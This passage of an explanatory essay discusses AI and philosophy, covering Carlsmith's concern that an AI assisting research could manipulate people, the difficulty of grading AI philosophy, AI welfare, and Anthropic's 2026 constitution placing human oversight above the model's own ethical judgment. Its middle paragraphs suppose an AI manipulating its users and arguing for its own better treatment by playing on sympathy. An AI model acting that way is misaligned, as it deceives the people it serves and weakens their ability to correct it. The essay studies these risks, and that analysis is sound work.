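Carlsmith himself identified manipulation as an exception. Nearly every advanced AI that people work with, including those helping with the research, will be in a position to manipulate them. A system that can predict how someone will react to each way of making a point has to choose one, and the line between explaining and manipulating may be subtle. That line has to be right before people rely on the AI's help, so for Carlsmith where to draw it is a philosophical question with a deadline.

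The main objection is that nobody can grade AI's help with philosophy. People can test an AI's forecasts against events, but Carlsmith conceded that philosophy never provides that kind of feedback. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog is hopeful about AI philosophers but still calls this the biggest part of the challenge. In January 2024, Dai warned in a comment under *AI doing philosophy AI generating hands* that partial progress might be worse than none in one respect. Almost nobody then trusted AIs to do philosophy because they were so bad at it, but somewhat better AIs could give people a false sense of security.

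That stage may have begun. Strohmaier (2026) reported in *AI for Philosophy* that journals were receiving significant numbers of AI-written papers of dubious quality, and predicted that AI systems would eventually drive a significant portion of philosophical research. Experts can still reject a bad paper, but it is less clear what they would do with one they could not follow.

Carlsmith replied that an AI's philosophy need not be perfect, or even exactly human. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest when it matters, and an AI that is unsure can often ask. This answer is reasonable where people can recognize a mistake once they see its results. It is weakest for manipulation, where the mistake itself may keep people from recognizing it, and he acknowledged this when he called manipulation more urgent than the other issues.

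On his approach, people do not need a theory of machine consciousness before they build the next few generations of AI. They could take simple precautions and return to the question later with help from more capable AI. But that AI would have an interest in the answer. If it argues that it deserves better treatment, its users need to know whether it is giving them reasons or playing on their sympathy. People therefore need to decide what counts as manipulation before they settle the question of AI welfare.

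### Anthropic: a character without a theory

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, a long description of the character it wants the model to have, which it uses in training. The constitution does not commit Claude to utilitarianism or any other ethical theory, and it uses words such as "good" and "wise" in their ordinary senses. Hibbard had objected to undefined words like these in the Singularity Institute's guidelines. Anthropic leaves them undefined on purpose, relying on what the model has learned about how people use them.

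According to *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, the constitution also expresses the hope that Claude will hold its values as things it "cares about and endorses", rather than out of pressure or fear. The essay connects this with the philosopher Gary Watson's account of free agency, in which a free agent acts on the values it endorses on reflection. A model trained on the document may well say that it endorses its values, so its saying so is weak evidence that they are sound.

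The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that some critics accuse the firms of "ethics-washing", or hiring philosophers to look more ethical than they are. The philosopher Oisín Keohane, quoted in the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026), was more measured. He said that "anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it", but that the question was no longer merely academic, since Anthropic had refused to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. That refusal is evidence about the company, but offers little evidence of how the model would act if the decision were its own.

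Carlsmith's point about new situations raises a deeper objection. A good character is a reliable guide in cases like those it was formed on, and nobody knows how Claude's would carry over to a world changed by superintelligence. The constitution responds by putting human oversight first for now. Under it, Claude should not undermine people's ability to correct it, even when its own ethical judgment points the other way, because training may have given it bad values unnoticed. This approach resembles the Singularity Institute's 2001 proposal for an AI that treats its goals as possibly mistaken. Human oversight makes unfinished philosophy much less dangerous, provided it still works when the model is more capable than its overseers.

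Anthropic has made a promise about AI welfare without settling whether AI systems have moral status. Its constitution, as quoted in the same essay, commits the company to working toward a future that treats AI systems appropriately "in light of the truth about their moral status". Before the deadline, this requires only that people remain able to find out the truth and act on it. Finding out is hard because the company's training influences what Claude says about its own experience, which makes Claude's reports unreliable evidence. The company would also find it hard to act on the truth, since it earns its money by running Claude and doing so would cost it money if the answer were unwelcome.

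### The phrase in 2026

Bostrom's phrase has reappeared now that AI companies employ philosophers. Semafor's *AI revolution boosts work for philosophers*, a short news item from June 2026, quotes a philosophy graduate who called this "probably the best time to be a philosopher since Aristotle." It argues that establishing what humanity's values are becomes more urgent as AI becomes more powerful, and calls this the "philosophy with a deadline" that Bostrom warned of in 2014.

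Semafor's version has Bostrom's urgency but sets a somewhat different task. Bostrom proposed indirect normativity so that nobody would have to settle ethics in time. Semafor applies the deadline to one of the oldest questions in philosophy, and the people facing it are philosophers employed by AI companies. This is closer to the content claim than to Bostrom's advice.

Universities are also receiving money to study such questions. *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026) reported in October that the London School of Economics had received $5.3 million for a research group on the largest problems AI might bring. Its subjects include value, rational choice, and how to weigh the interests of beings that are "human, animal, or perhaps even artificial". The gift is large for a philosophy department, but OpenAI's median researcher would use AI worth that much at list prices in about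 six years, at the rate the company reported for October.

Bostrom now describes a less dramatic kind of deadline. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he told Raskin that anyone who wants to contribute may have only a "brief window of opportunity" between when an issue emerges and when "it is settled one way or another." On this description, there are many deadlines, and events can settle a question that no philosopher has answered. The window for contributing on AI welfare might close when a legislature fixes the legal status of AI systems, or when so many businesses depend on running them that nobody wants to reopen the matter.
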